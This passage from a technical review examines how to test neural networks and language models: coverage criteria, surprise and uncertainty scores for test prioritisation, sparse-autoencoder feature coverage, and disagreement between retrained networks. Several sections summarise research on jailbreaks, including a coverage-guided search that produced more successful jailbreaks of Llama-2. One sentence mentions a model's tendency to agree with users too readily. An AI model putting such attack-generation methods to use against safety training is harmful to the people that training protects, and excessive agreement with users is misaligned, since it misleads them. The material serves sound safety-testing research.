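The paper gives two figures for how much more errors raise coverage than noise does, and both are tiny. The results section adds up the rises over 33 combinations of model type and setting, which gives 2.757 for noise and 2.849 for errors, a difference of 0.28 percentage points per combination. The abstract gives 0.32% without showing the calculation, and this figure seems to leave out NLC. The rises printed in the paper's table add up to only 1.520 for noise and 1.596 for errors, which would make the difference 0.23 points per combination.

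Averaging over such different criteria hides some contrasts. In decoder-only models, errors raised neuron coverage at 0.75 by more than twice as much as noise did. Causal coverage also responded more strongly to errors than to noise in these models, but the original texts covered only about 2% of the links it counts, so it hardly affects the average. These differences may reflect how much of the text was changed rather than the errors themselves, since attack software keeps changing a text until the prediction flips and may therefore change more of it than random noise does.

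### Variety and the search for errors

Coverage did better as a measure of variety. Ren and colleagues repeated the test that Yuan and colleagues had used on image classifiers, with altered copies of a small subset of the texts. For classification, coverage was highest for the original texts and lowest for the smaller set of copies, as expected, in 26 of 33 combinations of model and setting. The paper reports 44 of 56 when translation and summarisation are included, although its tables contain only 55 combinations.

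Boundary, strong activation and causal coverage did best on language models, where they always gave the expected order. The two versions of NLC, which had beaten most older criteria on images, gave that order in only three of six classification cases. The scoring is harsh on NLC, however. Its basic version always ranked the original texts well above both sets of copies, with 0.180 against 0.105 and 0.113 in Llama-2, and failed only because it ranked the smaller set of copies above the larger one. Both sets contain variations on the same few texts, so the larger one may not be more diverse.

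The result of the second test of variety is less disputable. The test compared 2,500 texts from one class, 5,000 from the same class, and 5,000 divided equally between two classes. Coverage rose in that order in 30 of 33 combinations. For strong activation coverage in Llama-2, the values were 29%, 33% and 45%, so replacing half the texts with texts from a second class raised coverage much more than doubling the number of texts. This agrees with what Ming Yan and colleagues found for classifiers.

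Ren and colleagues also used coverage to guide a search for errors. They started from 1,000 texts and generated 10,000 new ones by replacing words with synonyms, changing tenses and repeating words. If a new text raised coverage without causing an error, the program kept it for further changes.

| Guide | Errors among 10,000 new texts | Time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,589 | not given |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 | 97 s |
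| Boundary coverage | 1,815 | 115 s |
| Strong activation coverage | 1,801 | 157 s |
| All three | 2,045 | 265 s |

The abstract's gain of 4.56% is the difference between 20.45% and 15.89%, so it is in percentage points. The combined guide found 29% more errors than the unguided search. The introduction gives a gain of 3.35%, which does not match any result in the paper. Neuron coverage alone added only 15 errors.

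A gain of 29% would be useful, but it may not come from coverage alone. The guided search makes further changes to texts it has already changed, while the unguided search is described as changing the original texts. Texts that have been altered more are more likely to cause errors, but their meaning is also more likely to have changed. A fairer baseline would keep random texts and change them further. At the unguided search's error rate, a tester could also find the 456 extra errors by generating about 2,900 more texts, which might take less time than calculating coverage.

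For translation and summarisation, Ren and colleagues measured how much the new texts lowered BLEU, a score for how closely an output matches a reference text. BLEU fell by 7.1% without guidance and by 10.7% with all three criteria. The coverage-guided search took more than two hours.

### Rewordings and jailbreaks

Zhou and colleagues had earlier studied coverage using *jailbreaks*, which are requests worded to get a harmful answer that the model would normally refuse. They used four models with 125 million to 27 billion weights. Their thresholds for neuron coverage ranged from 0.1 in the smallest model to 50 in the largest, because typical activations differ so much between models.

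The experiment started with 1,500 ordinary queries and added 500 of another kind: rewordings, plain harmful requests or jailbreaks. Rewordings, such as "Name the capital city of France" for "What is the capital of France?", test nothing new, so coverage under a good criterion should hardly rise. The table shows the average rise in attention-layer coverage across the four models, relative to the starting value.

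| Criterion | Rewordings | Plain harmful requests | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLC | 2.8% | 1.7% | 44.0% |
| Neuron coverage | 3.2% | 6.2% | 15.2% |
| Top-k neuron coverage | 7.5% | 11.3% | 17.4% |
| TensorFuzz clusters | 24.1% | 23.3% | 45.9% |
| Top-k neuron patterns | 33.0% | 24.6% | 33.0% |

Top-k patterns did not distinguish jailbreaks from rewordings. Adding 500 of either to 1,500 queries raised the number of patterns by about 33.3%, the same proportion as the number of queries. Almost every query therefore formed its own pattern, as almost every photograph had in DeepGauge, even though the measure recorded only the most active neuron in each layer. Plain harmful requests raised the number by about 24.6% in all four models, which suggests that about 370 of the 500 requests were distinct and the rest were duplicates.

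Neuron coverage and NLC look much better, since they rose little for rewordings and a lot for jailbreaks. NLC was erratic, though, rising 109% for jailbreaks in the smallest model and 5% in Llama-2. In the feed-forward layers, jailbreaks raised neuron coverage by only 3.0% and NLC by only 3.9% on average.

It is less clear that these criteria respond to the model's failures. Jailbreaks often use long templates and unusual instructions, which could activate new neurons whether or not the attack works. Two of the four models had no safety training, and so no trained refusals to get around, yet jailbreaks still raised their neuron coverage more than plain harmful requests did (24.1% against 7.5% in the 12-billion-weight model). Zhou and colleagues also measured coverage before the model began to answer, and in the larger models the difference between jailbreaks and rewordings generally shrank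 at later tokens. They did not add 500 new ordinary queries for comparison, which would have shown how much coverage rises with any new request.

The experiment on generating attacks is more favourable to coverage. Another model rewrote five starting requests over several rounds, and the program chose which versions to develop further, either by their gain in neuron coverage or at random. In the fifth round, the coverage-guided search produced 32 successful attacks on Llama-2, compared with 12 for the random search. Both searches used the same rewriting method, so this is better evidence for coverage than a comparison between different tools, but the test was preliminary and used only one target model and five starting requests.

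### Counting harmful topics instead of neurons

Most neurons in a language model have little to do with safety. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, therefore measure coverage along a small number of directions in the model's *hidden states*, the lists of numbers that pass from one block to the next. The method works as follows:

1. Collect 100 harmful requests from all the categories to be tested. This is the calibration set.
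2. Run the model on them and record the hidden states in its middle layers.
3. Use principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the 64 directions along which these states differ most.
4. Measure how far each request in the test suite lies along each direction.
5. Count how many directions the suite reaches.

For a request $x$ with hidden state $h(x)$, the position along direction $v_j$ is

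$$f_j(x) = v_j^{\mathsf T}\,\big(h(x) - \mu_0\big)$$

where $\mu_0$ is the average hidden state of the calibration set. In the simplest of six criteria, a direction counts as covered if $f_j(x)$ exceeds 5 for at least one request. Two others adapt top-k and multisection coverage to directions. The remaining three count pairs of directions that are active together, groups of similar requests that the suite reaches, and groups for which it contains an outlying request.

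Wei and colleagues tested the criteria on three models with about 7 billion weights each, using two collections of harmful requests, SorryBench and ORBench. They added equal numbers of different requests to a base suite. The table shows the average percentage change for the six RACC criteria, then for five neuron-level criteria.

| Added requests | SorryBench | ORBench |
|---|---|---|
| More harmful requests | 5.8 / 8.8 | 11.0 / 7.9 |
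| Rewordings | 1.7 / 7.8 | 6.7 / 21.7 |
| Harmless requests | 0.8 / 21.6 | 2.7 / 43.3 |
| Successful attacks | 7.7 / 9.6 | 17.9 / 12.9 |

Adding harmless requests to the test suites raised RACC very little, but it raised the neuron-level criteria more than adding successful attacks did. This gives RACC a clear advantage for safety testing. The result is less informative about the neuron-level criteria in general, because they are meant to respond to any new behaviour, and a harmless request is new to a suite of harmful ones. Plain neuron coverage also had little or no room to rise, since the base suites already covered 99% to 100% of the neurons.

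RACC was also better than the neuron-level criteria at choosing tests. Wei and colleagues mixed useful harmful requests with an equal number of rewordings and harmless requests, then ranked them in batches by how much coverage they added. Halfway through the SorryBench ranking, the score for finding useful requests was 70% with RACC and 25% with the neuron-level criteria. The neuron-level criteria did worse than random selection, which would score about 50%.

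RACC also increases with the number of harm categories in a suite. When suites of 100 requests covered ten categories instead of two, its average rose by 52%, compared with 1% for the neuron-level criteria.

The evidence that RACC responds to successful attacks in particular is weaker. For Vicuna on SorryBench, successful attacks raised RACC by 7.63% and additional harmful requests raised it by 7.62%. In two later experiments with the same default settings, the figures were 10.2% against 5.8% and 7.9% against 7.7%, so the result depends a good deal on which requests are drawn. Wei and colleagues' SorryBench results contradict their statement that successful attacks consistently raised coverage more than additional requests when they varied each criterion's settings. Successful attacks did not raise coverage more in any of the 12 settings for the three criteria based on single directions.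 In the simplest criterion's default setting, they did not raise it at all, while additional requests raised it by 3.2%.

A likely reason is that the calibration set contains only harmful requests. Without harmless examples for comparison, the analysis finds how these requests differ from each other, mostly in topic, but not what makes them harmful. One direction, for example, corresponds to weapons and another to self-harm. The request that most increased the coverage of pairs was a harmless question about how the model protects user data from hackers.

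Coverage therefore depends heavily on the calibration set. Wei and colleagues calibrated RACC on two categories of harm and tested suites of equal size. RACC was 10% lower when one of a suite's categories differed from the calibration set's and 25% lower when both did, compared with a suite that matched both. They reasonably present this as evidence that the measure follows its intended concepts. But a suite that explores a kind of harm missing from the calibration set will also tend to get a low score, even though it may be the suite a tester needs.

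RACC also depends on the number of calibration requests. With only 10, successful attacks added 0.7% to the score and rewordings added 1.0%, so RACC no longer separated them, partly because 10 requests can define at most nine directions. With 20, attacks again added more than rewordings (4.6% against 2.8%), but replacing some requests in the suite with successful attacks still lowered the score. With 50, this replacement no longer lowered it.

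### Features from sparse autoencoders

RACC finds a few dozen directions for one purpose. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network used to find a much larger set of features in a model's activations. It learns to rebuild each list of activations from a small number of active features, many of which correspond to a recognisable subject or pattern. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained one with 16 million features on activations from GPT-4.

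Counting these features could make coverage easier to interpret, because a tester can learn more from an inactive feature labelled "legal contracts" than from an inactive neuron numbered 2,017. However, some features never become active. Like code that no input can reach, they would keep any test suite below full coverage.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is Enough*, avoid this by counting only features that are relevant to a task and active somewhere in a large reference collection. If $F_{\text{ref}}$ is the set of these features and $F_{\text{data}}$ the set of relevant features that a smaller data set activates, their measure is

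$$\mathrm{FAC} = \frac{|F_{\text{data}}|}{|F_{\text{ref}}|}$$

A feature counts as active if its highest activation across a text's tokens exceeds a threshold. Averaging the activations instead could hide a strong response to a single word. A language model labels which features are relevant to the task.

This coverage correlated at 0.95 with a model's performance after training on the data. Li and colleagues also generated texts to activate missing features, and 2,000 of them improved a model's ability to follow instructions about as much as 300,000 examples from an earlier method. These are strong results for choosing training data, but they do not show that a test suite with higher feature coverage finds more failures, because a model can learn from varied examples even if it already handles most of them correctly.

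In *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2025) measured how strongly ten common benchmarks activate each feature of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. A few features dominated, including one for English football, while most had low coverage. The benchmarks missed 314 features entirely, about 1% of the total. Some of the least covered features concerned how an assistant should behave when asked to play a role.

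A feature missing from a benchmark is a gap only if it is relevant to what the benchmark tests. A mathematics test, for example, does not need to cover football. When Bohacek and colleagues had a language model judge relevance, it rated only 5% to 35% of the features as relevant to any given benchmark. The method also cannot detect a missing subject if the autoencoder has no feature for it.

Bohacek and colleagues do not rely on coverage alone to find a model's weaknesses. For each feature $c$, they average the model's scores on a benchmark, giving more weight to questions that activate the feature strongly:

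$$\text{score}(c) = \frac{\sum_i m_i\, s_{c,i}}{\sum_i s_{c,i}}$$

Here $m_i$ is the model's score on question $i$, from 0 to 1, and $s_{c,i}$ is the feature's average activation over the question's tokens. Suppose a feature has an activation of 0.9 on a question the model gets wrong and 0.1 on one it gets right. The feature's score is 0.1, although the model answered half the questions correctly. The method recovered known weaknesses, such as a tendency to agree with users too readily. Unlike neuron coverage, it uses the correct answers, so it needs a labelled benchmark but can link a feature directly to failures.

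## Scoring single inputs by surprise and by uncertainty

Coverage gives one number for a whole test suite, but a tester who has 10,000 unlabelled images and can pay for 1,000 labels needs to know which images to label. Labels are expensive. According to *DeepGini*, more than 49,000 workers spent about nine years labelling ImageNet, a collection of millions of photographs. *Test prioritisation* scores the inputs and sorts them, with those the network is most likely to get wrong first. The tester labels them in that order until the money runs out.

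Surprise scores measure how far an input's activations lie from those seen in training. Uncertainty scores measure how undecided the network's output probabilities are.

Researchers usually judge a ranking by the *average percentage of faults detected* (APFD), a measure from ordinary software testing. The name is misleading for networks, because the measure treats every wrong prediction as a separate fault. If $n$ inputs include $k$ wrong predictions, and $o_i$ is the position of the $i$-th of these in the ranking, then

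$$\mathrm{APFD} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} o_i}{kn} + \frac{1}{2n}$$

With 20 inputs and five wrong predictions, a ranking that puts the five first scores 0.875, one that puts them last scores 0.125, and a random order averages 0.5. A perfect ranking of $n$ inputs with $k$ wrong predictions scores $1 - k/(2n)$, so the maximum is 0.995 for a network that is wrong on 1% of inputs but only 0.85 for one that is wrong on 30%. Some studies rescale the scores to remove this effect, which makes scores from different papers hard to compare.

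### Surprise adequacy

Jinhan Kim, Feldt and Yoo proposed surprise adequacy in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*. They record the activations each training input produces in a chosen set of neurons and call them the input's *activation trace*.

The likelihood-based version estimates how densely the training traces fill the region around the trace of a new input. It places a small bell curve on each training trace and averages the heights of these curves at the new trace, which gives a density $\hat f(x)$. The score is

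$$\mathrm{LSA}(x) = -\ln \hat f(x)$$

A density of 0.1 gives a score of 2.3, and a density of 0.001 gives 6.9. Using every neuron would take too much computation, so the score uses one layer and leaves out neurons whose activations hardly vary. For a classifier, the comparison is only with training inputs of the input's predicted class.

The distance-based version uses two distances. The first, $d_a$, runs from the new trace to the nearest training trace with the same predicted class. The second, $d_b$, runs from that training trace to the nearest one in any other class. The score is their ratio:

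$$\mathrm{DSA}(x) = \frac{d_a}{d_b}$$

Suppose a digit classifier reads a new image as a 7, and the image's trace over two neurons is (3, 0). The nearest training 7 is at (1, 0), and the training image of another digit closest to that 7 is at (5, 0). Then $d_a = 2$, $d_b = 4$ and the score is 0.5. A second image, also read as a 7, has the trace (1, 3). It has the same nearest 7, so $d_b$ is still 4, but $d_a = 3$ and the score is 0.75.

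The ratio mainly measures how far an input is from its predicted class, relative to the local gap between classes. Kim, Feldt and Yoo present it as a sign of how close an input is to the boundary between classes, but it can mislead. In the example, the first image lies exactly halfway between the 7 and the other digit, yet the second image gets a higher score despite being 5 units away from the other digit. The ratio also needs classes, so it does not suit a network that outputs a steering angle.

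Surprise coverage applies either score to a whole test suite. It divides the range from 0 to an upper limit $U$ into equal buckets and measures the share of buckets that the suite reaches. With $U = 2$ and four buckets, inputs that score 0.3, 0.4, 0.75 and 2.6 cover two buckets, or 50%. The last input doesn't count because its score is above the limit. The limit is meant to exclude inputs that are extremely surprising but irrelevant, such as a traffic sign shown to an animal classifier.

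In the original experiments, classifiers of digits and small photographs were less accurate on the more surprising test images. Kim, Feldt and Yoo also tried to separate adversarial examples from ordinary images by surprise alone. They measured success by the chance that a random adversarial example is scored as more surprising than a random ordinary image. Guessing would give 50%. With the distance-based score, calculated from all neurons, the chance was 97% to 99% for digits and 72% to 93% for photographs, depending on the attack.

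These results depended heavily on the choice of layer. For photographs, the likelihood-based score from an early layer reached 93% against the fast gradient sign method and 79% against an attack that takes many small steps. In the last layer tested, it reached 59% and almost 100%. For digits, the same score separated Carlini and Wagner's adversarial examples 99% of the time in the first layer but 38% in the last hidden layer, where they looked less surprising than ordinary images. The distance-based score was steadier for digits, at 97% or more in every layer. A tester who does not know what kind of failure to expect cannot be sure of picking the right layer.

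### Uncertainty in the output probabilities

Feng, Shi and colleagues ignore the hidden layers altogether in *DeepGini*. If the network gives class $c$ the probability $p_c$, their score is

$$\xi = 1 - \sum_{c} p_c^2$$

For the probabilities (0.9, 0.1), the score is $1 - 0.81 - 0.01 = 0.18$. For (0.5, 0.5), it is 0.5, the highest possible value with two classes. The score is the chance that two random draws from the predicted probabilities give different classes.

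Several older scores use the same information, including 1 minus the highest probability, a score based on the margin between the two highest probabilities, and the entropy, $-\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$. With two classes, they all rank inputs in the same order as DeepGini, but with three or more they can disagree. For example, DeepGini gives 0.5 and 0.56 to inputs with probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), so it ranks the second as more doubtful. The score of 1 minus the highest probability gives them 0.5 and 0.4, so it ranks the first as more doubtful.

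None of these scores can detect a confident error. If a network assigns 99% probability to the wrong class and 1% to the right one, DeepGini gives the input a score of 0.02, which ranks it near the bottom with thousands of easy inputs that the network classifies correctly. This happens when the network has learned a wrong rule in training and applies it with high confidence, and the tester may then never label an example of the fault. Poor calibration, meaning predicted probabilities that do not match observed frequencies, does less harm because a ranking uses only the order of the scores.

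Feng and colleagues compared DeepGini with coverage-based rankings on 10,000 digit images. They scored each ranking with a version of APFD rescaled so that a perfect ranking gets 1. DeepGini scored 0.984 and took 0.45 seconds. Surprise coverage scored 0.658 and took 9 seconds with likelihoods or almost 20 minutes with distances. Multisection coverage scored 0.599 and took more than nine hours. Plain neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.75 scored about 0.385, worse than a random order. The first 22 images covered every neuron the whole set could cover, so new coverage could not help rank the other 9,978.

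One of their baselines, top-k neuron coverage, looks wrong. It scored 0.023, close to the score of the worst possible order. Each input covers the same number of neurons under this criterion, so after the first 86 images the order should be arbitrary and the score near 0.5. The program may have broken ties in a way that happened to put the errors last.

### Coverage, surprise and uncertainty side by side

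In *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, Weiss and Tonella (2022) repeated the comparison with their own code and more baselines. They tested 39 ways of ranking inputs on four tasks and trained 100 networks for each task, because chance differences in training can change the results. For each network, they ranked the inputs in an ordinary test set and in a larger set that also contained corrupted inputs, such as blurred images or reviews with typing errors.

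They deliberately avoided adversarial examples. Many attacks change an image only until a wrong class becomes slightly more probable than the correct one, and DeepGini easily flags images whose class probabilities are this close. Real errors don't necessarily have such close probabilities.

The table shows APFD in per cent, first for the ordinary set and then for the set with corrupted inputs. *Dropout* switches off random neurons during training. The researchers also kept it on during prediction, ran each input 200 times and measured how much the predictions varied.

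| Score | Digits | Clothing | Small photographs | Film reviews | Time for digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGini | 98.2 / 87.8 | 86.4 / 72.4 | 70.9 / 68.9 | 73.5 / 68.9 | 1 s |
| 1 minus highest probability | 98.2 / 88.1 | 86.4 / 72.3 | 70.8 / 68.8 | 73.5 / 68.9 | 1 s |
| Variation under dropout | 97.4 / 90.6 | 83.7 / 73.1 | not run | 60.4 / 56.6 | 221 s |
| Distance-based surprise | 92.5 / 69.7 | 76.7 / 71.5 | 61.2 / 57.9 | 66.2 / 65.2 | 1,060 s |
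| Likelihood-based surprise | 87.5 / 65.1 | 61.0 / 64.3 | 49.8 / 47.3 | 55.8 / 56.1 | 152 s |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 38.6 / 45.0 | 41.3 / 45.4 | 48.6 / 46.5 | 26.5 / 30.8 | 11 s |

DeepGini beat coverage and surprise on every task, but it had no significant advantage over the simplest score, 1 minus the highest class probability. The two tied on film reviews because, with only two classes, they always rank inputs in the same order.

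The scores for photographs are lower partly because the highest possible score is lower. These networks were wrong on about 31% of the ordinary photographs, so a perfect ranking would score about 85%. DeepGini got roughly 60% of the way from a random order to a perfect one, compared with about 97% for digits. Uncertainty is therefore most reliable where the network makes few mistakes, and a tester of a weak network can expect to find many errors far down the ranking.

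Surprise did better as a raw score than as coverage. Weiss and Tonella put surprise coverage at roughly 65% for ordinary digits, against 92.5% for the raw distance-based score, although they call the difference mild elsewhere in the paper. A large difference is plausible because surprise coverage groups scores into buckets and rises as a suite fills more of them. Ranking by coverage therefore moves some unsurprising inputs to the front of the queue, where a tester looking for failures does not want them.

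Distance-based surprise also takes a lot of computation, because it compares each new trace with the whole training set. Weiss and Tonella calculate that a fast parallel version could need more than 98 gigabytes of memory for traces of 1,600 neurons and 60,000 training images. They credit earlier work, apparently *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy* (2021), with showing that a sample of the training data gives acceptable results.

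Surprise came much closer to uncertainty in an earlier experiment. Byun, Sharma and colleagues (2019), in *Input Prioritization for Testing Neural Networks*, trained four digit classifiers on one collection of handwriting and tested them on another. They ranked the images by entropy, by dropout with 100 runs and by distance-based surprise in the last layer:

| Network | Accuracy on new handwriting | Entropy | Dropout | Surprise |
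|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95.7% | 94.8 | 93.6 | 94.3 |
| B | 89.7% | 91.1 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
| C | 86.1% | 89.3 | 89.4 | 89.0 |
| D | 72.9% | 87.9 | 88.0 | 88.1 |

The scores in each row are almost equal. This may be because activations near the output carry much the same information as the output probabilities. For network B, adding one more layer to the surprise score lowered it from 91.0 to 87.1. There was only one network of each design, so small differences mean little.

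These figures make the rankings for the weaker networks look better than they are. Byun and colleagues divide the area under each ranking's curve of detected errors by the area for a perfect ranking. On that scale, a random order scores about 51% for network A but 58% for network D, so the ranking worsened more between the two than the table suggests. Byun (2022), in *Manifold-based Testing of Machine Learning Systems*, concludes from the same experiment that the network matters more than the choice of score. He adds that the top 20% of inputs contained 80% of the failures. That cannot be true of network D, which got 27% of its images wrong, because 20% of the images could contain at most 74% of its failures.

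The same study included two networks that guide a taxiing aircraft by estimating its position and angle from a simulated camera image. Because these networks don't output classes, entropy and distance-based surprise can't be used on them. Dropout scored 86.2 and 77.6 with 100 runs per image, and about three points less with ten. One image that dropout ranked as uncertain showed an intersection where the runway's centre line was missing, which is a plausible place for such a network to fail.

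### Using the top-ranked inputs for retraining

A tester can add the newly labelled inputs to the training data, but the gains over random selection were small. In Weiss and Tonella's experiment with corrupted digits, retraining on randomly chosen inputs gave 95.5% accuracy. Choosing them by DeepGini instead added 0.9 percentage points, by distance-based surprise 0.8 and by dropout 1.2. For corrupted film reviews, distance-based surprise added 0.5 points over random selection and DeepGini 0.4. Some coverage rankings did worse than random selection.

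Byun and colleagues had mixed results when they retrained networks with 600 added digit images. Network A reached 98.0% accuracy with images chosen by entropy and 98.2% with images chosen by surprise, compared with 97.5% with random images. Network D reached 89.9% with entropy and 91.9% with surprise, compared with 90.6% with random images. They retrained only once in each case, so chance could explain much of the differences.

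Ranking by likely failure also tends to select many similar inputs. APFD counts each failure among them, even if all come from a single fault that labelling a few would have revealed. Weiss and Tonella name diversity and the search for particular root causes as goals for future work. One answer is to combine a ranking with a criterion that favours variety. In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, Byun and colleagues found that prioritisation clearly improved test suites built with coverage criteria.

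### Combining uncertainty with distance

Surprise can in principle catch some of the confident errors that uncertainty misses, namely those on inputs unlike the training data. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality*, combine the two ideas in a method called DuFP:

1. Record the activations of all training inputs in the layer before the output, grouped by their correct class.
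2. For a new input, estimate how dense each class is around it from the distance to its near neighbours in that class.
3. Calculate an ambiguity score, which is high if another class is about as probable there as the predicted one.
4. Calculate an atypicality score, which is high if the predicted class has few training examples nearby.
5. Put both scores on a logarithmic scale, stretch each to run from 0 to 1, and average them, usually with a weight of 0.8 on ambiguity and 0.2 on atypicality.

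DuFP was compared with 22 other rankings on four image classifiers and two text classifiers, each with ordinary, corrupted and adversarial test data. It had the highest APFD in 14 of the 18 cases and the second highest in the other four. It beat DeepGini by an average of 5.9%, mostly because of the adversarial sets. The average gain, calculated from the printed results, was 12.7% on those sets, 2.8% on ordinary data and 2.1% on corrupted data.

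The simple uncertainty scores did well against every method except DuFP. Margin and entropy had an average rank of 5.8, and no specialised method published since DeepGini, other than DuFP, ranked better. They also took less than a tenth of a second once the network had produced its outputs, while DuFP took between 11 seconds and 19 minutes, and multisection coverage took more than 100 hours on one network.

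DeepGini did no better than a random order on adversarial versions of three image sets, scoring between 49.6% and 51.6%. This seems to contradict Weiss and Tonella's warning that adversarial examples favour it. The difference probably depends on how far the attack goes. An attack that stops as soon as the label changes leaves the network with low confidence in its answer, while one that keeps increasing the loss can make it confident in a wrong answer. The type of attack alone does not explain the low scores, since DeepGini scored 0.991 when Feng and colleagues used three of the same attacks.

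Li and colleagues ran every surprise method as coverage, so their comparison is not a fair test of surprise. Most of these methods scored close to 50%, as expected after bucketing. Raw distance-based surprise would have been the natural method to compare with one that also uses distances to training examples.

Neuron coverage scored only 26.5% for film reviews in the earlier study, evidently because the misclassified reviews strongly activated fewer neurons. Reversing its order would have scored 73.5%, as high as DeepGini, but a tester cannot rely on reversing it because the direction changes from task to task. In Li and colleagues' experiments on ordinary data, ranking by the number of active neurons scored 28% for one text classifier and 67% for a classifier of house numbers.

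### Text classifiers and language models

Most of the evidence on language concerns models that choose a label. Li and colleagues used BERT to sort news into four topics and encyclopedia entries into 14 categories. On the ordinary test sets, DeepGini scored 85.1% for news and 90.7% for encyclopedia entries, and DuFP scored 86.3% and 95.6%. Uncertainty therefore works for transformers as well as for image networks, at least when there are few possible answers.

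A model that writes free text has no such list. Li and colleagues note that DuFP does not apply to generative systems, because it needs a predicted class and these systems' failures are not misclassifications. *Adaptive Testing for LLM-Based Applications* (2025) selects tests for applications that insert a user's text into a fixed prompt. It repeatedly picks the input farthest from those already run, and the most promising distance measure was how poorly two texts compress together. This ranking needs no probabilities or activations, but it only spreads the tests over different inputs and does not estimate which ones the model will get wrong.

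## Disagreement between separately trained networks as an estimate of error

Ranking unlabelled inputs by uncertainty helps a tester decide which ones to label first, but it does not show how many of them the network gets wrong. One way to estimate that number is to train the same network a second time and count how often the two versions predict different labels. For networks $h$ and $h'$ and $n$ unlabelled inputs, the *disagreement rate* is

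$$\mathrm{Dis}(h,h') = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[h(x_i)\neq h'(x_i)]$$

Without further assumptions, the disagreement rate only loosely limits the error rate. When two networks disagree on an input, at least one of them is wrong, as in DeepXplore's search. If each network has an error rate of $e$, they can disagree on at most $2e$ of the inputs, which happens only if they never fail on the same input. If they make exactly the same mistakes, they never disagree. Two networks that are each wrong on 10% of images could therefore disagree on anywhere from 0% to 20% of the images.

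### How close the two rates are in practice

Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) reported that two networks trained on separate data disagree about as often as each is wrong. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, found that this nearly holds even when both networks learn from the same data. The method is more practical this way because the second network needs no labelled examples of its own.

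The two networks in each pair differed in their starting weights, the order of their training data, the data itself (each network got a different half), or both data and starting weights. Most were versions of ResNet-18, an image classifier, trained on images of house numbers or on small photographs in 10 classes (CIFAR-10) or 100 classes (CIFAR-100). The researchers also varied the width, learning rate, batch size and other settings, and trained each network until it classified nearly all its training images correctly.

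Each row of the table is an average over 100 networks trained with one fixed group of settings on sets of 10,000 images. The error rates are high because the training sets are small.

| What differed between runs | CIFAR-10, error / disagreement | CIFAR-100, error / disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Data and starting weights | 33.6% / 34.8% | 67.9% / 69.5% |
| Data | 34.1% / 35.4% | 68.2% / 69.8% |
| Starting weights | 33.7% / 30.7% | 68.1% / 59.5% |
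| Order of the data | 33.5% / 30.2% | 67.9% / 58.8% |

Disagreement slightly overstated the error when the networks were trained on different data. When they were trained on the same data, as a tester would normally do, it understated the error by about 3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 9 on CIFAR-100.

Disagreement also tracked how test error differed between settings. On CIFAR-10, $R^2$, which is 1 for a perfect fit, was between 0.94 and 0.998, and Kendall's $\tau$ was between 0.81 and 0.95. Part of this correlation comes from the large difference between networks trained with and without data augmentation (random alterations of the training images). Within each of these groups, $\tau$ was between 0.58 and 0.89, so disagreement is less reliable for ranking networks with similar error rates. The disagreement and error rates differed more for fully connected networks trained on a complete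 set of handwritten digits, but were close again with only 2,000 training digits.

In one comparison on CIFAR-10, the disagreement rate between a single pair of networks differed from the error rate by an average of 11%, relative to the mean of the two rates. Averaging over four pairs reduced the difference to 3%. Using more pairs reduces the effect of chance differences between runs, but it cannot remove a gap that all pairs share, such as the one on CIFAR-100.

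A small labelled sample would often estimate error as well as disagreement does. For the CIFAR-10 networks, about 250 labelled images give an estimate with a standard error of 3 points, the same size as the gap for different starting weights. On CIFAR-100, about 30 images match the gap of 9 points. Disagreement could save more labels for an accurate network. If the true error were 5% and a pair's disagreement differed from it by 11% of that value, a tester would need about 1,500 labels to match it. But disagreement requires a second training run, which for a large language model would cost far more than labelling a few thousand answers.

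### Why calibration makes them equal

Jiang and colleagues explain the near-equality by *calibration*. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days when they forecast a 70% chance of rain. Here, the probabilities come from an *ensemble*, a collection of separately trained networks, and the probability of a class is the share of those networks that predict it.

If the ensemble of runs is calibrated, then among all the images for which 90% of runs predict class A and 10% predict class B, A is right for 90% and B for the other 10%. A randomly chosen run is wrong if it predicts A and the answer is B, or the other way round, so its expected error is $0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.18$. Two randomly chosen runs disagree if one predicts A and the other B, which also has probability 0.18. The two probabilities are equal because calibration means that the right answer is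 A as often as a second run predicts A.

If A is right for only 70% of the images, the expected error rises to $0.9 \times 0.3 + 0.1 \times 0.7 = 0.34$. Disagreement stays at 0.18, because its calculation does not involve the right answers. If A is right for all the images, the error falls to 0.10 and disagreement overstates it. In general, if a share $q$ of the runs predict A and A is right for a share $r$ of the images, then

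$$\text{error} - \text{disagreement} = (2q-1)(q-r)$$

When every run predicts A, $q$ is 1 and disagreement is zero, so the difference is the share of images that all the runs get wrong.

The equality holds for the group as a whole but not for each image in it. In the calibrated example, runs are wrong 10% of the time on an image of A and 90% of the time on an image of B, while two runs disagree 18% of the time on either. Nakkiran and Bansal found many inputs with more disagreement than error and many with less. This contradicts a simpler explanation they had considered, in which all runs classify easy inputs correctly and guess at random on hard ones, because the two rates would then be equal on every input.

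The argument extends to any number of classes. Let $v_k(x)$ be the share of runs that predict class $k$ for input $x$, and let $Y$ be the right answer for a random input $X$. Then

$$\text{expected error} = \mathbb{E}\big[1 - v_Y(X)\big], \qquad \text{expected disagreement} = \mathbb{E}\Big[1 - \sum_k v_k(X)^2\Big]$$

The second formula is the average DeepGini score, calculated from votes instead of one network's probabilities. The two formulas are equal under *class-wise calibration*, which requires $P(Y=k \mid v_k(X)=q) = q$ for every class $k$ and every vote share $q$.

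Jiang and colleagues prove that a weaker condition, *class-aggregated calibration*, is enough:

$$\frac{\sum_k P(Y=k,\; v_k(X)=q)}{\sum_k P(v_k(X)=q)} = q$$

Suppose 70% of runs predict "cat" for each of 100 images, of which 60 show cats, and 70% predict "dog" for each of another 100, of which 80 show dogs. Neither class is calibrated, but the majority label is correct for 140 of the 200 images, or 70%. Even this condition is stricter than necessary, because deviations at different values of $q$ can also cancel.

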